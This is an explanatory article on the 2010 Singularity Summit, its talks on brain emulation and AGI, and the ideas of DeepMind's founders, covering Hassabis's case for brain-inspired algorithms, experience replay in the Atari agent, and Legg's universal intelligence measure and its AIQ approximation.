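# The 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco: its talks on neuroscience and artificial general intelligence, and its part in the founding of DeepMind

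## What was the Singularity Summit of August 2010, and what was said there?

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the future of human and machine intelligence. The nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) ran it from 2006. The fifth Summit, held on 14 and 15 August 2010 at the Hyatt Regency hotel in San Francisco, had more than twenty speakers. The best known were the inventor Ray Kurzweil and James Randi, a stage magician who also debunked paranormal claims. Two other speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were about to found DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google later bought. Through the Summit they met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who became DeepMind's first large investor.

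The organisers' press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), names eleven speakers, but not Hassabis or Legg. The event listing that Michael Anissimov (2010) posted as *Singularity Summit 2010 Emerging Technologies Conference* ends its advertising with a line that better fits the summit's part in the founding of DeepMind: "The Singularity Summit is where Founders meet."

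### The Summits and their money

The first Summit met at Stanford University in 2006. According to Laughing Squid's *The Singularity Summit 2010* (2010), its founders wanted a venue where leading thinkers could explore the subject, whether they were scientists, enthusiasts or sceptics. Attendance grew from about 600 at the second Summit, in the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco (Reason, 2007), to 800 at the fourth, in New York, where tickets cost $498 (Forbes, 2009). For 2010 the organisers took a ballroom with 1,100 seats, though the press release gave the attendance only as "hundreds".

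The Lifeboat Foundation (2010), another nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, listed tickets at $485 until 1 July, $585 for the rest of that month and $685 from August. Students paid $100 less, and anyone who brought in friends at full price saved $100 for each, so a student with four such friends could attend free. The Summit also raised money for SIAI, and each ticket counted as a tax-deductible donation.

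Thiel had given the Institute over $100,000 by 2009, according to Forbes, and in 2010 he lent his San Francisco apartment for the opening reception, which a reporter describes in The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*. He had also appeared on stage at the 2006 Summit and spoken about financial markets and macroeconomics in 2007 and 2009. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* has no talk by him for 2010. Other financiers were interested too. Two hedge fund managers from London told Forbes that they had flown to the 2009 Summit because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

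### The Singularity, AGI and reinforcement learning

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines or enhanced minds surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The information theorist John von Neumann suggested the idea in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, developed it after finding that he could not write convincingly about a future full of minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ant's. In a 1993 paper presented to NASA, he described the change as "a throwing away of all the previous rules". He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to those dates in notes he wrote a month before the Summit.

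Kurzweil had popularized a rather different version of the idea. Vinge stressed that nobody can see past the event, while Kurzweil used exponential curves of technological progress to predict dates. He expected computers to overtake people in intelligence by about 2029 and the Singularity to occur by about 2045.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A chess program, by contrast, is narrow, because nothing it has learned helps it read a letter. Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source AGI project called OpenCog and spoke at the Summit, told The Independent that an AGI would handle many kinds of problems, including some its programmers had never considered.

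Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by reward. The program observes its situation and acts, and its surroundings return a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Nobody shows it the right move, so in a game it may have only the score to learn from, and it has to work out which earlier moves earned a point that arrives much later. The method matters here because Legg defined intelligence in his talk in terms of an agent collecting rewards.

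In 2010 most AI researchers worked on narrow problems and avoided AGI. Forbes reported that many computer scientists and engineers were sceptical of the Singularity and of the enthusiasm around it, though the sceptic it quoted, Ariel Rabkin, was a Berkeley doctoral student who had not been to the Summit. A show of hands at the 2009 Summit is better evidence. The engineer Itamar Arel asked who expected AGI within ten years, and about a fifth of the audience raised their hands, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Arel was surprised to see so few. These people had paid nearly $500 to hear about the Singularity, so ordinary computer science departments were unlikely to be more optimistic.

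### Why a conference on AI invited biologists

Each Summit had its own emphasis, and in 2010 it was intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for raising human intelligence by technical means. Michael Vassar, then president of the Institute, called it "the other route to the Singularity". The argument is that people with better minds would build better technology, including technology for improving minds, and the people improved by it would build better technology still. An AI that redesigns itself would set off the same feedback, but intelligence amplification starts with the human brain.

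The summit's guests included neuroscientists, bioengineers and a specialist in mice that can regenerate tissue, because improving a brain requires knowing how it works, how to connect a device to it and how to repair living tissue.

Yet the talks that best fitted the theme may not have taken place. The press release listed Allan Snyder, who used magnetic pulses to the skull to enhance particular mental abilities, and Joe Tsien, who had made mice and rats smarter by altering the molecules involved in learning. Neither name appears in the later index of talks, but the index has gaps, so they may still have spoken. Without them, the programme had little on making anyone cleverer. Most of the neuroscience was about whether a machine could copy what the brain does.

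### Building a mind from a brain

Kurzweil spoke by video link under the title "The mind and how to build one". He said that "our tools for peering into our brains are improving at an exponential pace", and argued that better scans would reveal how the brain's parts operate, so engineers could then build machines on the same principles. He joked to the audience that he did not want to "simulate the brain mindlessly", and explained in Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* that the aim was to find the brain's principle of operation, which did not strictly require a grand simulation.

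The date in that headline started a dispute. It was also hard to reconcile with what The Independent's reporter heard, that full modelling and simulation of the human brain was two decades away, around 2030. Gizmodo also reported a hardware forecast from Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's research on brain-like computing. IBM expected its Sequoia supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 thousand trillion operations a second, by the following year, with more powerful machines two or three years off. Such figures help in judging whether a computer could run a model of the brain, but not whether anyone would know what to put in the model.

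The first day closed with a debate on that subject between Sejnowski, head of the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, and Dennis Bray, a biologist at Cambridge. The question in its title was whether science would soon "realistically emulate biological systems". The ambitious version of this is whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain's physical structure in a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. *Singularity Summit in San Francisco, 14-15August* (2010) records that Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds, a satellite conference for people who hoped to do this, took place in the same hotel over the two days after the Summit.

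An attendee who wrote about the debate for SmartData Collective describes both sides. Bray spent half an hour on how a single cell works and how much about it remained unknown. He then said that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with a great many poorly understood connections, and that other processes adjust those connections. He asked how anyone could model a machine on something so far from being understood.

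Sejnowski played a computer simulation of a neuron releasing a chemical transmitter, set to the music of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He accepted that the complexity was daunting, but said that computing power was growing exponentially. He added that an incomplete model is still useful, because researchers can learn from its failures what is missing and where to look next.

This is a good defence of modelling as a research method, but it supports any particular date less well, since nobody knew how many pieces were missing. It also leaves open how much of Bray's detail matters. An emulation has to include the chemistry inside each neuron if thinking depends on it, but a far coarser model would do if most of that chemistry only keeps the cell alive. The attendee left closer to Bray's view, convinced that every layer of complexity would reveal another.

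The organisers had made Sejnowski's position sound bolder than it was. They wrote in the press release that he "believes we are just ten years away from being able to upload ourselves", that is, to copy a mind into a computer. In his own Scientific American article, he expected an understanding of the brain to lead to devices with cognitive abilities, such as cars that drive better than people, and wrote that "some" predicted a first wave of results within the decade. *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, also in Scientific American, objected even to this and mocked the step from more data and faster computers to a working artificial brain. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because data and computing power can both grow for a long time without anybody finding out how the brain works.

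Bray's doubts were about replicating brain tissue, not about AI. In his essay *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) saw "every reason to be optimistic" about machines performing the same mental functions as people. The debate often conflated the two questions, but the attendee at SmartData Collective noticed the difference. He wrote that early aviators studied birds, but the machine that finally flew was not much like one, and that the jet that had brought him from Newark moved more like an octopus than an eagle. Earlier that day, in a talk on combining neuroscience with machine learning, Hassabis had argued for a middle course between copying the brain and ignoring it.

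Brian Litt, a neurologist and engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, covered the past, present and future of brain-machine interfaces, devices that record from the brain or stimulate it. Of the talks on the programme, his came closest to the subject of amplifying intelligence with hardware. Irene Pepperberg, known for teaching an African grey parrot named Alex, spoke on where the study of nonhuman intelligence was heading. She was due to consider the ethics of enhancing animals and of creating new intelligent life less powerful than people, whereas the Institute usually worried about intelligence more powerful than people.

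### Narrow and general intelligence

On the second day the programme returned to AGI. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, asked whether the design principles of natural intelligence could lead to breakthroughs in AI. According to a preview in We Blog the World (2010), he would look at general intelligence through the narrow intelligences that evolution has produced. Tooby was well known for arguing that the human mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by a problem our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat.

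He then joined Goertzel, Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, on a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence". The panelists held opposing views of intelligence, and the difference matters for building AGI. If human intelligence is a large collection of special tools, a builder of AGI may have to make the tools one by one, and success at one task would be little evidence of success at others. If it rests on some general ability to learn, a builder can look for that ability directly and test it on many tasks at once. Legg had just presented work that took the second approach, a formula that scores an agent across every environment a computer could simulate. The human case does not settle which approach AGI requires, since evolution could have produced a bundle of special tools even where a simpler general method was possible.

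In the remaining talks, Goertzel spoke on using AI against ageing, Ellen Heber-Katz on a strain of mouse that regrows damaged tissue, Lance Becker on reviving people near death, Ramez Naam on biotechnology for environmental problems, and José Cordeiro on energy. Mandayam Srinivasan discussed enhancing bodies and brains, and Steve Mann, who had worn computers for decades, played "House of the Rising Sun" on an instrument made of water jets.

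### How much the speakers said about danger

According to Reason, the Institute existed to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. Vassar put the stakes crudely at the reception, telling The Independent's reporter that the future held either death by robot for everyone or eternal life. The programme itself included little about the danger from AI.

In 2010 Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading writer on the risks of AI, argued for the benefits of technology. His talk, "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism", was a piece of moral philosophy that defended the common-sense view that people should make life better, against moralists who object to longer lives or enhanced abilities. The index of talks shows more attention to risk in other years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks in 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI"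 in 2007, "Cognitive biases and giant risks" in 2009, and friendly AI again in 2011.

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and entrepreneur, began with evolution and described humanity and its machines merging into a "planetary superorganism". He doubted that human values would survive the process, but did not seem much troubled by this. He told the reporter that people should enjoy living through such times.

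David Hanson, who built robots with lifelike faces, was more hopeful. He wanted to teach robots morality by giving them characters that people could care about. He argued that people who did not feel that robots were part of the family would pick a fight with them, and "the smarter they get, the more dangerous it ...". Hanson was thinking mainly of conflict started by human hostility, so his argument does less to address the Institute's concern that a powerful machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, however fond of it people were.

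In conversation off stage, the speakers disagreed considerably. Goertzel would not have been shocked by a Singularity in 2015, and thought Kurzweil played down the "irreducible uncertainty" of creating things far more capable than their makers. Hassabis said he was not a singularitarian and found the idea "a bit Californian". He thought AI was so far from being dangerous or sentient that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers.

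### Reception and recordings

Aaron Saenz, who reviewed the Summit, complained that no speaker had opposed the idea of the Singularity. The programme supports his complaint. Bray attacked only one route to the Singularity, and Randi's talk, on whether scientific consensus exists, was about how to judge experts in general. Earlier Summits had come closer to keeping the founders' promise to include sceptics. The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough" in 2006, and the science journalist John Horgan debated the Singularity with Kurzweil in 2008. The Independent's reporter had to look outside the 2010 speakers to find open dissent, which came from Stewart Brand, a veteran of the Californian counterculture, who approved of the nickname "Rapture of the Nerds".

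The organisers first put twelve sessions online, including the talks by Hassabis, Legg, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, the debate and the panel. The later index has twenty entries for 2010. It leaves out Yudkowsky and Cordeiro, whose recordings were in the first batch, and Anita Goel, a physicist and doctor on the published programme. There are far fewer written records. Volunteers reported finishing transcripts of talks from 2008, 2009 and 2011. One volunteer promised to transcribe Litt's 2010 talk but never reported doing so. Anyone who has not watched the videos therefore depends on accounts by attendees and reporters, who wrote mostly about Kurzweil and the brain debate.

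Even the videos are incomplete. In the recording of Hassabis's talk, the camera stays on him while he explains a graph that viewers cannot see. One viewer looked for the slides on Hassabis's university web page but found only his scientific papers.

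## What did Demis Hassabis propose, and how has the idea fared?

In his talk on Saturday 14 August 2010, Hassabis proposed building AGI by finding out which algorithms the brain uses and writing them as software, without copying the brain's wiring. He was then 34 and a research fellow at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London (UCL). Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, calls the talk "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", while the organisers posted the video as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Systems neuroscience is the study of how whole brain circuits, rather than single cells, carry out functions such as memory.

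Hassabis came to the subject from video games. He programmed the hit game Theme Park as a teenager, ran his own studio until 2005 and then began a PhD on memory and imagination. In *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), a Kurzweil Library interview from two days before the talk, he said that "it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

### The routes he rejected

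Researchers in symbolic AI, which was popular in the 1980s and 1990s, write out the facts and rules that a thinking machine needs. A symbolic medical program, for example, might have a rule that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. Such programs are brittle, because they have no way to handle a case that falls outside their rules. They also take a lot of work to extend, because somebody has to write every new rule and check that it does not conflict with the old ones.

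Hassabis thought the mind was too subtle to write down in this way. He gave an example much later, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined hand-written rules of thumb with a huge search through possible moves. The same approach never worked for the board game Go, where every piece has the same value and strong players judge a position by pattern and intuition.

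The other route was whole-brain emulation, which Sejnowski and Bray debated later that day. Hassabis compared the size of the task to mapping every star in the universe. He told The Kurzweil Library that AGI was at least 50 years away by this method, and gave IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain project as examples. He also thought such projects studied the wrong thing. In the talk, he said it was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

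### Marr's three levels

The Excel comparison rests on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that to understand an information-processing system, one has to find out what it computes, which algorithm it uses and what physical parts run the algorithm. One of his examples was a cash register, which computes the sum of the prices. Its algorithm might be the one children learn at school, which adds the digits column by column from the right and carries any excess to the next column. Metal wheels and electronic circuits can both run this algorithm, and somebody with a complete map of the wheels might still not recognise it.

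Hassabis thought that AGI researchers had neglected the brain's algorithms. Symbolic AI described what a mind does, with little regard for how the brain does it, and whole-brain emulation aimed to copy the brain's physical structure directly. He expected the engineered version of a brain algorithm to look quite different from the original, since silicon does not have the constraints of living tissue.

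This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but nobody can observe an algorithm directly. Hassabis told the audience that new techniques had begun to make the work feasible, especially functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain while a person does a task. But fMRI averages over large numbers of neurons and several seconds, so it is better at showing where something happens in the brain than how it happens.

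Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later ran an experiment close to the Excel comparison. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s chip, which engineers already understood exactly, as it ran three early video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped only one game, which might have passed for a discovery in a brain, but their analyses did not recover how the chip processed information. The result supports Hassabis's complaint about transistors, but it also counts against his own plan, because he had to infer the brain's algorithms from much the same kinds of data.

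### From seeing to concepts

By 2010 researchers had some good brain-inspired programs for perception. HMAX, from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, imitates the layers of the visual cortex. Some layers detect patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layers above them keep only the strongest response from neighbouring positions and sizes, so the program can still recognise a cat that has moved or come closer. (The Kurzweil Library mistakenly describes HMAX as a model of retinal cells.) Hierarchical temporal memory, from Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, also has layers, but it learns which patterns tend to follow one another.

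Neither program could form an abstract concept. A city can appear as a skyline, a street or a dot on a map, and the heaviness of an object is not visible. Hassabis said there were no good machine-learning algorithms for forming such concepts from perception. His group at UCL was trying to find out how the brain does this, using methods that ranged from brain imaging to recordings of single cells.

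His candidate mechanism was replay in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. Most of the evidence came from rats. As a rat runs along a track, certain hippocampal cells fire in sequence, each at a particular place on the track. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that had fired together during a run tended to fire together again when the rat next slept. Later recordings showed whole sequences replaying about twenty times faster than they had occurred during the run.

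Hassabis was interested in what the rest of the brain learns from replay. The hippocampus can store an episode after a single exposure, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. Replay lets the cortex learn repeatedly from an episode that happened only once. The hippocampus also replays episodes that brought a reward or a strong emotion more often than others, so the cortex trains on a sample that differs from raw experience. For example, a child may burn a hand on a stove once in a day of thousands of harmless touches. A learner that gave every touch equal weight would learn little from the burn, but one that replayed it many times could learn a general lesson about hot things.

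It is less clear that replay closes the gap between perception and concepts. Replay affects which experiences the cortex learns from and how often, but the cortex still needs a way to extract what those experiences have in common, and replaying the same episodes does not provide one.

Hodson adds that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned Hassabis's PhD findings. His best-known paper from that period had reported that people with amnesia also had difficulty imagining new experiences. The evidence for replay comes mostly from the recordings from rats, so the case for it does not depend on that dispute.

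Both the talk and the interview Hassabis gave two days earlier were about how to build AGI. Hodson's account of the talk does not mention any danger from AGI, and Hassabis did not raise the subject in the interview.

### Replay in the Atari agent

DeepMind's first well-known program, the deep Q-network (DQN), relied on replay. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and more fully in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which Hassabis and Legg co-wrote. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that it received about 20,000 pixels and no information about where the ball was. For months it lost every game of Pong 21–0.

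For each possible action, the network estimates the total reward that the program can expect if it takes that action. Mnih and colleagues write this estimate as Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a the action. After the move, the program has received a reward r and sees a new situation s′, so it can calculate a better-informed estimate:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward it has just received plus the largest total future reward it predicts for any next action a′ in the new situation. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training moves Q(s, a) slightly towards this sum.

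Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order adapts to whatever is on the screen and loses what it learned elsewhere. For example, if the ball stays on the left for a while, the network gets better at the left side and worse at the right. DQN therefore stored each step (the situation, action, reward and new situation) in a memory of about a million recent steps, and trained on small batches drawn from it at random. This separated neighbouring steps and let the network learn from each one several times.

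In the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues switched replay off in five games. These are the average scores after a shortened training run, with the rest of the program unchanged:

| Game | With replay | Without replay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 | 97% |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 | 86% |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 | 61% |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 | 65% |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 | 66% |

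Replay clearly mattered a great deal, but it is doubtful how much credit neuroscience deserves. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis*, he said that DeepMind had more or less borrowed the technique from neuroscience. But Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had published it in 1992, and the 2013 paper cites his work. Lin's reasons were practical. Trial and error is slow and sometimes costly, so a program should reuse each experience, and a network may forget what it has not seen for a while. His paper appeared two years before Wilson and McNaughton's report on sleeping rats. The 2010 talk was therefore not the source of experience replay, though the brain research may well have encouraged DeepMind to try it.

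DQN also lacked the bias towards rewarding or emotional memories that Hassabis had emphasised in the talk. He told Y Combinator that DQN replayed successful sequences many times, but the published program chose steps uniformly at random, so it was no more likely to replay a step that earned a point than one in which nothing happened. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), by Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind, added a bias towards steps where the agent's estimate had been badly wrong. The resulting agent outperformed uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. This is closer to the idea in the talk, although it favours surprise rather than reward or emotion.

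### The programme in 2017

Hassabis kept to his thesis as DeepMind grew. His lecture in Microsoft Research's *Symposium* (2016) was again about how systems neuroscience could help develop AGI. He stated the idea most fully in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review written with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and help researchers decide whether an existing one is worth pursuing.

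Dopamine is the standard example of evidence from the brain supporting an existing algorithm. Computer scientists had developed temporal-difference learning, which includes DQN's update rule, partly from ideas about how animals learn. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and others found that dopamine cells in monkeys signal much the same kind of prediction error that temporal-difference learning uses. A laboratory deciding whether to spend years on reinforcement learning could take this as a sign that the method belongs in a general intelligence. Such influence is hard to check afterwards, because it affects what people choose to work on and leaves no trace in the algorithm.

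The review described biological plausibility, or similarity to the brain, as "a guide, not a strict requirement" for engineers. One of its examples was elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method for learning one task after another. It estimates how much each connection in a network matters to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change, much as some connections in the brain seem to stabilise after learning.

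### What language models did to the argument

Also in 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and combines information from them accordingly. Its inventors were working on machine translation. A main advantage was processing a whole text in parallel. Most of the later progress came from larger networks, more text and more computing power, with little new neuroscience.

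This was awkward for Hassabis, because he had thought the brain's help was most needed with abstract concepts. Language models learned to use ideas such as "city" and "heavy" from text, with nothing resembling a hippocampus. He acknowledged this in October 2023 on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). He said that five years earlier the discussion would have been about robots or simulations that learned concepts by acting in a world, but "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it".

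Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil of the Industrial Revolution, fuel that happened to be available and spared everyone a much harder step. He thought the best period for inspiration from neuroscience had perhaps passed. At Stanford in 2026, he said the success of transformers with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, went further on the same panel. He had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer did. He now suspected that digital networks were a better form of intelligence, one that could not have evolved naturally because it uses too much energy.

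DeepMind's preferences seem to have set it back. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, DeepMind underestimated the gains from scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. That attitude came as much from a general preference for science over engineering as from any theory about the brain.

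Still, language models owe something to neuroscience. Hinton credited the field with the basic idea that a large network of simple units can do complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections, which he said was not very plausible at first. He also traced dropout, a training method that randomly silences some units, to the observation that real neurons sometimes fail to fire. But Hassabis argued in 2010 that current research on brain systems would supply the missing algorithms, and language models are poor evidence for that more specific claim.

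Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the panel that borrowing ideas from the brain is difficult because neuroscientists have collected an enormous number of facts about it, and it is not at all obvious which ones are incidental. He thought there might be one, two or three more big ideas to take from it.

### Memory and continual learning

Memory is a reasonable place to look for another such idea, if there is one. A language model learns during training, but its connections normally stay fixed while people use it. What a user tells it goes only into the context window, the material the model can consider at one time. Training the network further on new material alone tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to the theory Hassabis drew on, the brain avoids this by replaying new episodes among old ones. Developers already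 do something similar when they mix old training data with new.

Hassabis has often named this weakness. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post from 2025, lists continual learning and an intuitive understanding of the physical world among the abilities he considered missing. Its author thought such a list hard to reconcile with Hassabis's forecast that AGI was only a few years away. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google colleague, he repeated that language models "don't continually learn" and have problems with memory. He also pointed out that the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible.

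He was more specific in April 2026, when he told Y Combinator that the brain is amazingly good at fitting new knowledge into old, partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. AI developers, he said, were "using duct tape" and shoving everything into the context window. People can hold about seven digits in working memory and a model can hold a million tokens, or small pieces of text, but some of what the model holds is unimportant or wrong. Finding the right item for a particular decision also takes work, however large the context window. A million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video.

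Hassabis thought there was about an even chance that AGI would need one or two more big ideas, and that otherwise gradual improvements to existing techniques might be enough. He did not claim that the solution had to come from neuroscience.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agrees that learning has to continue after training, but expects a different solution. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That algorithm keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network can go on learning, and it uses nothing like hippocampal replay. If Sutton is right, engineers may solve continual learning before anyone has worked out how the brain does it, as happened with abstract concepts.

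## How did Shane Legg propose to measure machine intelligence, and does the measure work?

Legg's talk, on the second day of the Summit, was about how to measure machine intelligence so that it could be plotted against time, as computing power can. He offered a formula that defines intelligence and a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), that estimates it. The formula has lasted as theory. AIQ ranked simple learning programs in a sensible order, but AI companies test their models in other ways.

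Legg, like Hassabis, was then a research associate at the Gatsby Unit. He had finished his PhD in 2008 at the University of Lugano under Marcus Hutter, whose theory of an ideal agent underlies the formula. According to the events site Upcoming, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize for his PhD.

### Judging a machine by what it does

Legg looked only at a machine's behaviour, which he compared with that of an ideal agent. He ignored how the machine works inside and how much it resembles a person.

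The best-known alternative is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, objected that this tests humanness rather than intelligence. To pass, a machine would have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. The test also gives only a pass or a fail, so it cannot be used to compare machines that all fail.

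Ignoring a machine's inner workings is more controversial. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, apparently without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter accepted that such a table could also score well on their measure. They did not mind, because a machine that succeeds in a very wide range of situations is remarkable however it works.

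In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter (2005) condensed what many psychologists had written into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." The setting is reinforcement learning, and an environment is whatever supplies the rewards. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

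### The formula

The universal intelligence measure turns that sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
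- Σ means that the formula adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, within the limit on rewards.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on pattern rather than size. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because any program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list.

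The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and it is the answer counted as correct on intelligence tests. Because the formula gives simple environments more weight, agents that make the same kind of guess score higher.

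A toy example has only two environments. Environment A has K = 3, so its weight is 2^(−3) = 0.125, and environment B has K = 6, so its weight is 2^(−6) ≈ 0.0156.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1125 + 0.0031 ≈ 0.116 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0250 + 0.0141 ≈ 0.039 |

Both agents average 0.55, but Agent 1 scores about three times as high because it does well in the simpler environment. Deep Blue scores low for the same reason as Agent 2. Chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the many simpler ones, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

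AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has by definition the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many environments, but its score gives the measure a fixed upper limit.

### How AIQ gets round the mathematics

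Nobody can compute the sum either. It has infinitely many terms, and to find K for even one environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program to see whether it produces the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which.

AIQ avoids the problem by sampling. The tester generates random bits until they form a complete program, then uses that program as the agent's environment. A particular 10-bit program has probability 2^(−10) of being generated, and an 11-bit program has half that. Short programs therefore get the required extra weight without anyone calculating K. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

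Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, called this the most interesting talk of the Summit. According to his account, Legg had tested programs on more than 1,000 environments and had done much of the work in the previous week. Notes from the talk give these scores:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 0 |
| Frequency | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, whatever it observes | 277 |
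| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation, one step at a time | 303 |
| Q(λ) | As Q(0), but also credits earlier steps for a later reward | 405 |
| Q(λ) with function approximation | As Q(λ), but also generalises between similar situations | 477 |

The units mean nothing outside the test, but the agents rank in the order most researchers would have predicted. More surprisingly, the frequency agent gets 58% of the top score even though it ignores everything it observes. This is probably because many of the sampled environments were so simple that an agent needed only to find one good action and repeat it.

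McCluskey wanted to know more about the environments. Legg told the audience that a full description would take a 50-page paper. He gave two reasons for trusting them: different subsets produced roughly similar results, and a person who tried a few found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

### The 2011 results

A year later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wrote their environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. They chose it because almost any random string of its symbols is a valid program. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that environments could be unpredictable, and discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.

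The first bit of each program decides whether its rewards count as positive or negative. Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, so the expected score of a random agent is zero. This and other statistical shortcuts reduced the number of trials they needed, but they still ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs in each test.

With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from worst to best: random, frequency, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) (a variant that adjusts its own learning rate) and MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. It learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials. Giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score, but extending its memory beyond about eight steps did not help.

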